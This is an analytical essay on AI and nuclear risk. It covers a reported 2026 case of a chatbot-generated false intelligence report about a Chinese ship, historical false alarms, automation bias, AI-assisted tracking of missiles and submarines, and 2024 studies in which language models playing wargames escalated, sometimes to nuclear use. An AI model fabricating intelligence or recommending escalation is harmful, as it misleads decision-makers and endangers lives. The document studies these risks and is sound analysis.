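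The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Later the same day, a defence official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence but would not discuss particular reports or alleged plans. The statement neither confirms nor denies the story. Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) carried it and noted that Beijing had not yet commented.

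Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the case. The senators also wanted these watchdogs inside government departments to investigate the strike on the school in Minab. Their letter relied on press reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cautions that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. No inspector general appears to have published findings yet.

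One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Perfil says too little is public to tell whether a boarding would have led to a clash, and nothing in the accounts suggests that either country put its nuclear forces on alert. The supposed nuclear components were cargo, but a TechRadar subheading called them "nuclear arms on board", which goes well beyond what CNN reported. Nuclear use would have required three steps, none of which follows automatically from the one before: China answering the boarding with force, both governments letting the clash grow into a war, and one of them choosing to use nuclear weapons.

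An earlier false report about a Chinese cargo involved no AI. In 1993, American intelligence claimed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US Navy ships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The false report in 2026 was riskier because the United States was already fighting in the region and its troops were preparing to board the ship themselves.

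If CNN's sources are right, the case is good evidence that a machine's error can pass through a military organisation and come close to an operation. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, since nobody has published the number of AI-assisted reports or the share that were correct. One source told CNN that chatbots had produced similar fabrications elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

A strike in Minab relied on false information. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its first years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism,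 and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. If he is right, the shortage of people able to check targets predates the software that now produces so many.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Warning centres had false alarms long before modern AI. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the signal. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors that it was false.

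He had several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radars, which should have detected the missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. Still, he later said that when he made the call, he thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the exhaust of rising missiles.

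The alarm came when Soviet leaders feared that Washington might be planning a first strike. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

The satellite system's software followed rules that engineers had written and had not learned from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. Petrov did not control any missiles. If he had reported an attack, more senior officers and then the political leadership would have had to decide what to do, and they might have doubted the warning too. Much of what the public knows about that night comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later.

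Petrov knew that he was looking at a machine's output, and he knew the machine's weaknesses. The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship in 2026 lacked this advantage, because the report looked like a colleague's considered judgement.

American warning centres have had similar scares. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario of a massive Soviet attack got into the live computers of the North American air defence command. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false missile counts, and officers again found no sign of an attack in the sensor data.

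No false alarm has led to nuclear use, which is some evidence that people and separate sensors can catch errors. But there have been few serious cases. If each of five had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 59 percent chance that all five would have passed without one. The record therefore doesn't rule out a risk that nobody would knowingly accept.

A machine-learning model trained on many examples of sunlight on high clouds could probably have learned to recognise what caused the false Soviet warning in 1983. But such examples would probably have been scarce, because the Soviet system had been in service for only about a year and the angle between sun, cloud and satellite that night was unusual. Designers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so they have to train and test their software on simulations and missile tests, and they cannot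 be sure that an attack would look the same.

### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack, and the chance of an attack in any period is one in a million. Over 100 million periods, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of its roughly 10,100 alarms would be true.

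Now suppose that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000. Over the same 100 million periods there would be 100,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 99,000, and the number of false alarms would still be about 10,000. An alarm would then be true 91 percent of the time. The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

P(attack | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior.

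| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

These inputs are illustrative because no nuclear state publishes its own. The results also depend heavily on the length of a period. One false alarm in 10,000 periods means one every 27 years if a period is a day, but about one a week if it is a minute.

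In peacetime, a higher detection rate hardly makes a warning more credible. If the system detected every attack, the figure in the first row would still be 1 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise it to 9 percent. A vendor's claim that an AI system misses nothing therefore gives an officer little help in deciding whether to believe a warning. Raising the detection rate also tends to raise the false-alarm rate, since a more sensitive detector usually reacts to more harmless events.

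Alarms are most convincing in a crisis because an attack already seems more likely. The machine and the signal may be the same, but an officer who would have dismissed the warning in a quiet year now has a reason to believe it. This reasoning is sound if the officer has correctly judged how likely an attack was before the alarm, but fear and bad intelligence can inflate that estimate in a crisis. If leaders think the chance of an attack before the alarm is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000, they will treat the alarm as 91 percent likely to be true when the correct figure is 9 percent.

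The false-alarm rate can also change during a conventional war, when both sides jam sensors, scatter their forces and fire missiles that a warning system might mistake for nuclear ones. If false alarms became ten times as common, an alarm would be true only half the time when the prior probability of an attack is one in 1,000. Software tested in peacetime would still use the old rate, and its operators might not know that the rate was out of date.

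People's expectations may also have made the false report on the Chinese ship harder to catch. The United States was at war with Iran over its nuclear programme, so a hidden shipment of nuclear components probably seemed more believable than it would have a year earlier.

A second sensor can do more good than a better first one. In the crisis case, an alarm is 91 percent likely to be true. If a radar with the same accuracy should be able to detect the missiles by then but detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to 9 percent. If the radar also detects missiles, the chance of an attack rises to 99 percent even in peacetime, when a single alarm is almost certainly false.

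All this depends on the two sensors failing for unrelated reasons. If half of the first sensor's false alarms would also set off the second, then when both sound an alarm in peacetime, they are right only about 2 percent of the time. Shared AI models raise the same concern. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay warning that the CIA, the State Department and the armed services are likely to rely on the same general-purpose models and overlapping data. Several assessments could then agree because they share one mistake, and a president might take the agreement for confirmation.

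The same essay notes that before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, Barack Obama's advisers looked at much the same evidence but disagreed about how likely bin Laden was to be there. The essay imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7 percent, which would look precise but hide what they disagreed about. Similarly, a leader warned that an attack is 91 percent likely would need to know how much of that figure came from the sensors and how much from somebody's guess about the enemy's intentions, which the figure alone doesn't show.

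How high the figure must be before a leader acts depends largely on whether the state's own weapons would survive an attack.

### How people treat a machine's advice

In these calculations the operator weighs an alarm correctly, but real operators may give it too much weight or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency.

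In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to events. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it. The students were not trained pilots and faced no consequences for mistakes, so the size of the effect may be different in a warning centre.

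Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. Participants gave a first answer, and some then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was. Everyone could then change their answer, so the researchers could see whose advice changed people's answers, and under what conditions.

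The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience of it were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also influenced the effect. The survey respondents were members of the public, so the results are a better guide to the direction of the bias than to how an experienced officer would behave.

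The pattern is still relevant to the Chinese ship. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* relays CNN's report that, according to several sources, younger analysts in particular are used to these tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. Using a chatbot every day makes someone familiar with it but doesn't teach them how it fails. A short training course could make matters worse if it gave analysts confidence without showing them the errors.

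Officers' attitudes are more guarded. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who has taught at the Army War College, surveyed officers at American war colleges about hypothetical military AI systems. He varied features such as how closely humans supervised the systems, and asked whether officers trusted them and supported their use. Officers could support a system without trusting it, and they trusted systems more when humans supervised them closely. Officers who support a tool without trusting it might use it and still check it. But they answered the survey with time to think, and their answers may not predict what they would do in practice, since the participants in Skitka's experiment would probably also have said that they meant to watch the gauges.

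Experience with air defence suggests that training and rules matter as much as individual attitudes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn and two colleagues at CSET compared the US Army's Patriot missile batteries with the Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The Army had trained its crews to rely heavily on the system's automatic functions, whereas the Navy's procedures required closer human control.

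In 1988, however, the Navy's Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. In this case, the crew would have done better to trust the computers more.

In December 2024 another American cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own fighters over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. In the preceding months, the crew had faced dozens of missiles from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The account does not mention AI, but the incident is an example of how hard people find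 it to drop a false identification under pressure, whatever its source.

These cases make having a "human in the loop" less reassuring. CHIP.pl observes that people took part at every stage of the ship episode. They asked the question, sent the report, planned the boarding and found the error. One source told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. A person is a useful safeguard only if they have access to the underlying evidence, time to read it and authority to stop the operation.

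Checks on AI in nuclear decisions have to start well outside the warning centre. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI throughout nuclear command and its supporting systems may give leaders "false confidence" in the information they receive. A promise that a human will decide does not address this risk. The paper recommends that governments examine the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that feed nuclear decisions, as well as the dedicated nuclear ones.

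### Whether AI takes time away or gives it back

Many critics of military AI fear that it will speed up decisions until nobody has time to catch a mistake. Supporters reply that faster analysis gives leaders more time to think. Both can be right, depending on what sets the deadline and what people do with the minutes they save.

Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI has put analysts under pressure to write and share reports more quickly. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes one source as saying, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Suppose ten analysts write five reports a day each, and their reviewers have time to check all 50. If AI lets each analyst write 15, the reviewers can check only a third of them. If 1 percent of reports contain errors, an average of one flawed report a day now goes out without review, where none did before. Even if AI halved the error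 rate, one would still go out every two days on average.

Supporters argue that because a missile's flight time is fixed, faster preparation would give a leader more time to decide. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes. If detection, assessment and preparing a briefing take 15 minutes and sending an order takes five, the leader has ten minutes to decide. If AI cuts the preparatory work to eight minutes, the leader has 17. Software could use part of that time to look for innocent explanations, such as a satellite launch or the position of the sun. It could also check ordinary intelligence. A program that compared the claim about the ship's cargo with the manifest might have stopped the report before the analyst sent it.

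The US State Department's arms-control bureau asked CNA, an American research organisation, to study how the bureau could reduce the nuclear risks of AI and secure its benefits. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) looked at how the United States, Russia and China were using AI and might use it later.

The argument that AI saves time is most convincing when the deadline does not depend on how fast either side works. A missile from another continent, for example, takes the same time to arrive however fast the defender's staff works. In a conventional battle, the time available depends on the enemy. If both armies cut their planning from a day to an hour, neither gains time to think, and both have less time to correct an error. Hill and Gerras expect this situation when they argue that a slower army will lose.

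The time AI saves must also go to the commander who needs it, but a headquarters can use it to process more targets instead. Hegseth has tied funding mainly to the use of AI and its effect on missions, so unless the Pentagon also measures accuracy, units have more reason to increase their output than to spend longer checking it.

Whether AI filters out errors depends on how independent the check is. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80 percent of false reports, so 20 percent get through. An AI checker that also catches 80 percent, for unrelated reasons, would cut that to 4 percent. If automation bias leads the reviewer to rely on the software and catch only 30 percent, 14 percent get through, which is still better than having no software. But if the checker uses the same model that wrote the report, it may repeat the same mistake. In the worst case, it catches nothing and the reviewer still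 catches only 30 percent, so 70 percent of false reports get through.

A leader with a secure second-strike capability has less reason to hurry, so a staff without AI may be quick enough. A leader who fears losing everything in the next ten minutes has more use for a fast, accurate system, but would also suffer most if it were wrong.

It is unclear whether officials faced a real deadline with the Chinese ship. Cargo ships move slowly, and in 1993 the US Navy followed the Yinhe for weeks while diplomats argued. If the ship in 2026 was about to reach an Iranian port, officials may have had only hours. Otherwise, they could have spent another day examining the manifest without losing the ship.

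## Finding and threatening nuclear forces

A leader whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack can spend another day checking a doubtful report. Even if AI is kept out of nuclear command, it could take away that time by helping an opponent find the weapons. An early paper, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controls a nuclear weapon.

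A state that fears for its second-strike capability can respond in several dangerous ways. It can move its missiles out of their bases, which an opponent may mistake for preparation to attack. It can plan to launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any have landed. A false alarm could then start a war. In a crisis, it may consider striking first, while it still has its weapons.

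### Where the argument comes from

The United States was already trying to use AI to target Soviet mobile missiles in the 1980s. A research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment was meant to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack the missiles, but the AI of the time was not good enough.

Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. States had relied on concealment and on hardening, such as concrete silos. According to King's College London's summary, more accurate weapons had made hardening less effective, and better remote sensing had made concealment less effective. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, which could worry Chinese or Russian planners.

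*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could badly damage nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed about how. In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), James Johnson, a British scholar of nuclear strategy, put more weight on inadvertent escalation. He argued that AI in conventional weapons could make a state fear for its nuclear forces even if nobody meant to threaten them.

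A country may also feel threatened by technology intended for use against another. The United States wants to be able to find the mobile missiles of a small nuclear power such as North Korea, and Geist and Lohn note that Russia and China fear the same technology could later work against them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) similarly describes the hunt as "spilling over into the nuclear arena".

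### Following one launcher

Russia and China both rely on mobile launchers, which are heavy trucks that carry nuclear missiles. To destroy one, an attacker has to detect, identify, track and hit it before it moves away.

AI probably helps most with detection. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software can search them for possible missile launchers. But better software cannot find a launcher that no sensor has recorded. Crews can wait in tunnels or under bridges, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and in darkness, but *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis, found them vulnerable to countermeasures that are cheap or already available. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald said that existing scholarship vastly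 underestimates how hard mobile missiles are to track because it assumes they will be operated badly.

Identification means telling a launcher from a timber lorry or a decoy. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train software on. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, and the attacker's software labels 90 percent of each correctly. The attacker would fire at 90 launchers and 40 decoys and leave 10 launchers untouched. Making the software less strict about what counts as a launcher would catch more of them, but the attacker would also waste more weapons on decoys.

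The defender can also try to fool the software directly. In one RAND workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts thought AI could track an enemy's launchers. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because small, deliberate changes to an image can make a machine-learning system misread it. A state that trusted such tricks might worry less about its missiles, but that trust might be mistaken because the state could not test these tricks on the enemy's real software.

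Mobile launchers are difficult to track because satellites pass overhead and leave. A launcher that drives at 40 km/h for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 20 km of where a satellite last saw it, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the gap between passes is five minutes, the area is about 35 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time between passes, so extra satellites help the attacker a great deal. AI also helps by predicting which roads the driver is likely to take and combining the last sighting with other intelligence.

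The launcher also keeps moving while the weapon is in flight. In RAND's model, even if the attacker knew exactly where the launcher was when the attacker fired, it would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads to cover one launcher after a ten-minute flight from a submarine. With 100-kiloton warheads, it would need five. An attack on 100 launchers would therefore take 300 to 500 warheads, not counting any used on decoys or silos.

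An attacker firing cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two nuclear warheads to destroy each launcher, and from a few minutes' flight away even conventional weapons might be enough. Geist and Lohn considered the conventional option especially dangerous because a threat to use it is easier to believe. These forces would have to sit close to the defender's territory, and the chance to use them might last only minutes. The attacker would be under pressure to strike in that time, and the defender to fire before losing its missiles.

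### Five survivors or none

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 50 percent chance of destroying all of them, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.3 percent against each one.

The defender's apparent safety depends on the launchers having separate weaknesses. If they all use the same type of radio, and AI finds a pattern in its signals that reveals their positions, the attacker could find all of them at once.

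| Assumption | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance against each launcher, all independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| 10% chance of a shared weakness that exposes all of them, otherwise as above | 4.5 | 10.5% |
| 95% chance that one weakness exposes all of them, otherwise all survive | 5 | 95% |

The top and bottom rows have the same average, but the chance of losing everything is about 160 times higher in the bottom row. Buying more launchers of the same type does little to protect a state against a weakness they all share. The state would do better to vary their radios, routes and hiding places, and to keep some weapons at sea.

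Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker as well. The bottom row includes a 5 percent chance that all 100 launchers survive, perhaps because one kind of netting stops the attacker's software from working. An attacker that expected five launchers to survive might then face all 100.

Experts also disagree about how many surviving weapons matter. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described two schools of thought in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI that raises the attacker's success rate from 80 to 95 percent is worth having under that policy, even though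 most academics would think it changes little. This helps explain why a government might pay for better tracking even if it never expects to destroy every weapon.

### Submarines

Submarines are the main reason to doubt that anyone could carry out a perfect first strike. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. A single missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing one submarine could ruin the attacker's plan.

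The size of the sea is a serious obstacle to using AI to find missile submarines. An optimistic plan would combine underwater microphones, detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field, satellites that look for faint wakes, and fleets of underwater drones. But American missile submarines can operate across tens of millions of square kilometres. If each sensor could hear a submarine 10 km away, covering 30 million square kilometres would take about 95,000 sensors, even with no overlap and no losses. The attacker would also have to place some of them in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

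Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026). He found a real improvement only in using AI to process sounds picked up by passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. He called the gain evolutionary and thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reached a similar conclusion about the next 20 years. He argued in part that no algorithm can fully make up for a quieter submarine in a noisier sea. He also argued that a country can install and maintain new sensors more easily near home, where they protect its own submarines, than in distant waters, where they would threaten another country's.

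Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to find than American ones. In the Cold War the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. China has six missile submarines in service, against 14 American ones. But Stefanick expects both Russia and China to keep theirs mostly in bastions, protected waters near their own coasts, where mines, aircraft and attack submarines can threaten any American submarine sent to hunt them. The United States also has fewer attack submarines for this task, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in the two main oceans in 1985.

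Bastions create a risk of inadvertent escalation. In a conventional war, American submarines might enter one to sink Chinese attack submarines and destroy a missile submarine by mistake, or come close enough to alarm Beijing. Conventional strikes on land carry a similar risk. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* states that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, though India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so conventional strikes near nuclear forces do not always lead to nuclear use.

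### Why fear can be enough

Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system can be destabilising if others merely believe it works. They also suggested that a system close to working might be more dangerous than one that already works.

The warning example from the previous section shows how belief could affect a decision. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, and *v* the chance, as the leader sees it, that waiting during a real attack would cost the state its whole arsenal. Let *L* be the loss if that happens, and *C* the loss from launching at a false alarm. Waiting then costs *qvL* on average and launching costs (1 − *q*)*C*. Launching looks better when

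*q* > *C* / (*C* + *vL*)

If a mistaken launch is five times as bad as losing the arsenal, a leader who sees a 10 percent chance of losing everything by waiting would need to be 98 percent sure that the alarm was real before launching. A leader who feels certain to lose everything by waiting would need to be only 83 percent sure. An alarm that is 91 percent likely to be true, like the one in the crisis example, would lead only the second leader to launch. The formula uses the leader's estimate of the arsenal's vulnerability, not its real vulnerability. These numbers are invented, and a leader who saw no point in retaliating would set *L* near zero and never launch, but under other numbers greater fear of losing the arsenal would still lower the certainty needed to launch.

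Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the same pressure to push nuclear states towards hair-trigger alert, where they have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. This is another security dilemma, because missiles on alert give the other side more reason to fear a first strike.

Winter-Levy pointed out that a state could suddenly get much better at analysing data it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. This might keep a rival calm for a while, but it could also lead the rival to assume the worst, since seeing no change would no longer be reassuring.

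Russia's behaviour partly fits the theory. It once planned to rely more on mobile missiles and give up large silo-based ones with several warheads each. According to Geist and Lohn, worries about American threats to the mobile missiles helped change that plan. Russia invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which would probably have to be launched during an attack to avoid being destroyed. It also developed the Poseidon torpedo to get around American missile defences. But these decisions came before recent advances in AI, so they are better evidence for the effects of fearing counterforce than for the effects of AI.

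### How Chinese experts see it

Chinese experts disagree about how much AI threatens China's nuclear forces. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 review of Chinese writing, cites a 2021 article in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper. The article warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy China's ability to retaliate, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Other experts in the review think American use of AI in nuclear command threatens China's second strike, and expect China to respond with missiles that are more mobile and better at getting through defences.

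Sceptics in the same debate reply that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos and lack the range to search remote mountains. They also doubt that anyone could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the sea. Chinese submarine specialists are more worried, because China has few missile submarines and they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. These views come from articles by scholars and officers and may not reflect what China's leaders think.

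Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, questions how sure of retaliation a state needs to be. His *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. It found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured", and China had put up with this for decades. His *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) explained that China relied on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an enemy could never be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. If that uncertainty is enough to deter, AI would undo deterrence only if it made an attacker nearly certain of success. In a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Wu judged it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its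 2010 level.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), explains that some Western analysts believe even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. But China no longer seems content with a vulnerable arsenal. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) warned that American weapons programmes could push China to expand its forces or adopt launch on warning. China has since built hundreds of missile silos, and the Pentagon thinks China's new early-warning network will give it the option to launch on warning, although China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons worried China long before modern AI, and its leaders may also want a larger arsenal for status or bargaining power, so AI is at most one of several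 causes.

### Attacks on command networks

An attacker could also try to stop surviving weapons from receiving orders. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. AI can search for flaws in software and help malicious code change itself to avoid detection. A successful attack might only delay the defender's response, but that could give the attacker time to hit more launchers.

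American nuclear command has more than 150 separate systems, some of which probably contain flaws that nobody has found. But they use different frequencies and software, and defenders can also use AI to look for flaws. An attacker can't test malicious code on the real network without risking discovery. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if Britain has been destroyed. Some states might go further and automate retaliation.

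The attempt could be dangerous even if it failed. An intruder who only wanted to read messages might look like one preparing to block them. Chinese analysts at the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2021 that an AI-enabled attack could leave too little time to identify the attacker, increasing the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially for a state that launches on warning.

### Whether concealment will keep pace

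Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) and his longer blog post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, make the strongest recent case that AI could enable a disarming strike. He imagines a surprise peacetime attack in the mid-2030s. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons, so an attacker would need to find only a few submarines at sea. The launchers share the weakness of being parked at known bases, and shared weaknesses like this make the independent calculation misleading.

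Pimpale's attacker relies on missile defence to stop any weapons that survive its attack. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and he gives each a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming the interceptors fail independently. Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs enough for a country to afford about 100,000 interceptors in space. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to get that far, and that it could improve its weapons faster than the defender could adapt.

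Other states would see the plan's 100,000 new satellites, even disguised ones, and might send their launchers out of garrison long before the network was complete. Keeping some launchers on the road would also make the surprise attack much harder and would not require advanced AI. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that defenders in general don't need to match the attacker's AI, because decoys, road netting and faster trucks are cheap. The attacker must be right about every weapon at once and can never rehearse the attack.

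Defenders could still lose their advantage for a time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nuclear forces change very slowly. Construction of America's first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and was due to finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. If AI sped up the search for submarines within two or three years, the navy could not redesign its fleet in time. Navies could change patrol routes and add decoys sooner. Sanchez's and Stefanick's findings also suggest that such a breakthrough is unlikely, but both worked from known technologies and could not rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet.

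Present evidence favours the sceptics, who argue that the United States, Russia and China will keep the ability to retaliate. But the measures that protect this ability could also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Winter-Levy himself warned that launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and that crews who stay off the radio to avoid detection are harder to control. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may give local commanders authority to fire.

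To address the fear more directly, Geist and Lohn suggested that states could agree, with inspections, not to place weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of the other side's mobile missiles. Inspectors would count missiles and aircraft, which is much easier than judging software. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) also considers how machine learning could help verify nuclear arms control. Negotiating the distance would be the hard part, because China would probably want American missiles kept out of Japan and the Philippines, where the United States wants them for a conventional war over Taiwan.

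## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Missile-hunting technology could make leaders afraid to wait. A language model could influence them more directly, by recommending an attack. Most of the evidence people cite for this danger comes from wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. Researchers have had language models play these games and counted how often the models choose nuclear weapons. Press accounts of the best-known study disagree about whether the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of games or carried them out.

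### The experiments of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) started this line of research with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which they simulated a world of eight invented countries. They modelled each country loosely on a real one and named it after a colour. Some countries wanted to change the international order and others wanted to keep it. In each simulation, one language model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

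Each day the model wrote private reasoning for each country and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. It could also send messages between countries. GPT-3.5 then summarised the day's consequences. The simulations started from a neutral situation, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The prompt described the models' actions as having real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

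Elbaum and Panter (2025) later repeated part of this experiment and described its scoring in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. The original team ran each simulation ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. One nuclear strike therefore cancels out 30 of the most peaceful actions, so a few rare events can greatly change an average.

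All five models escalated, and most did so even from the neutral start. The jumps in escalation were sudden and hard to predict. Countries tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Some of the written reasons for attacking were deterrence or the advantage of striking first. GPT-4-Base escalated more than the others, which suggests that the extra training made the others less prone to escalate.

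These models date from 2023, and newer ones replaced them long ago. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results. The design may also have contributed to the arms races, because one model played every country and any tendency to answer weapons with weapons would appear on all sides at once. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have acted more calmly.

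In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with people. They recruited 214 players from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president wanted to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order of priority.

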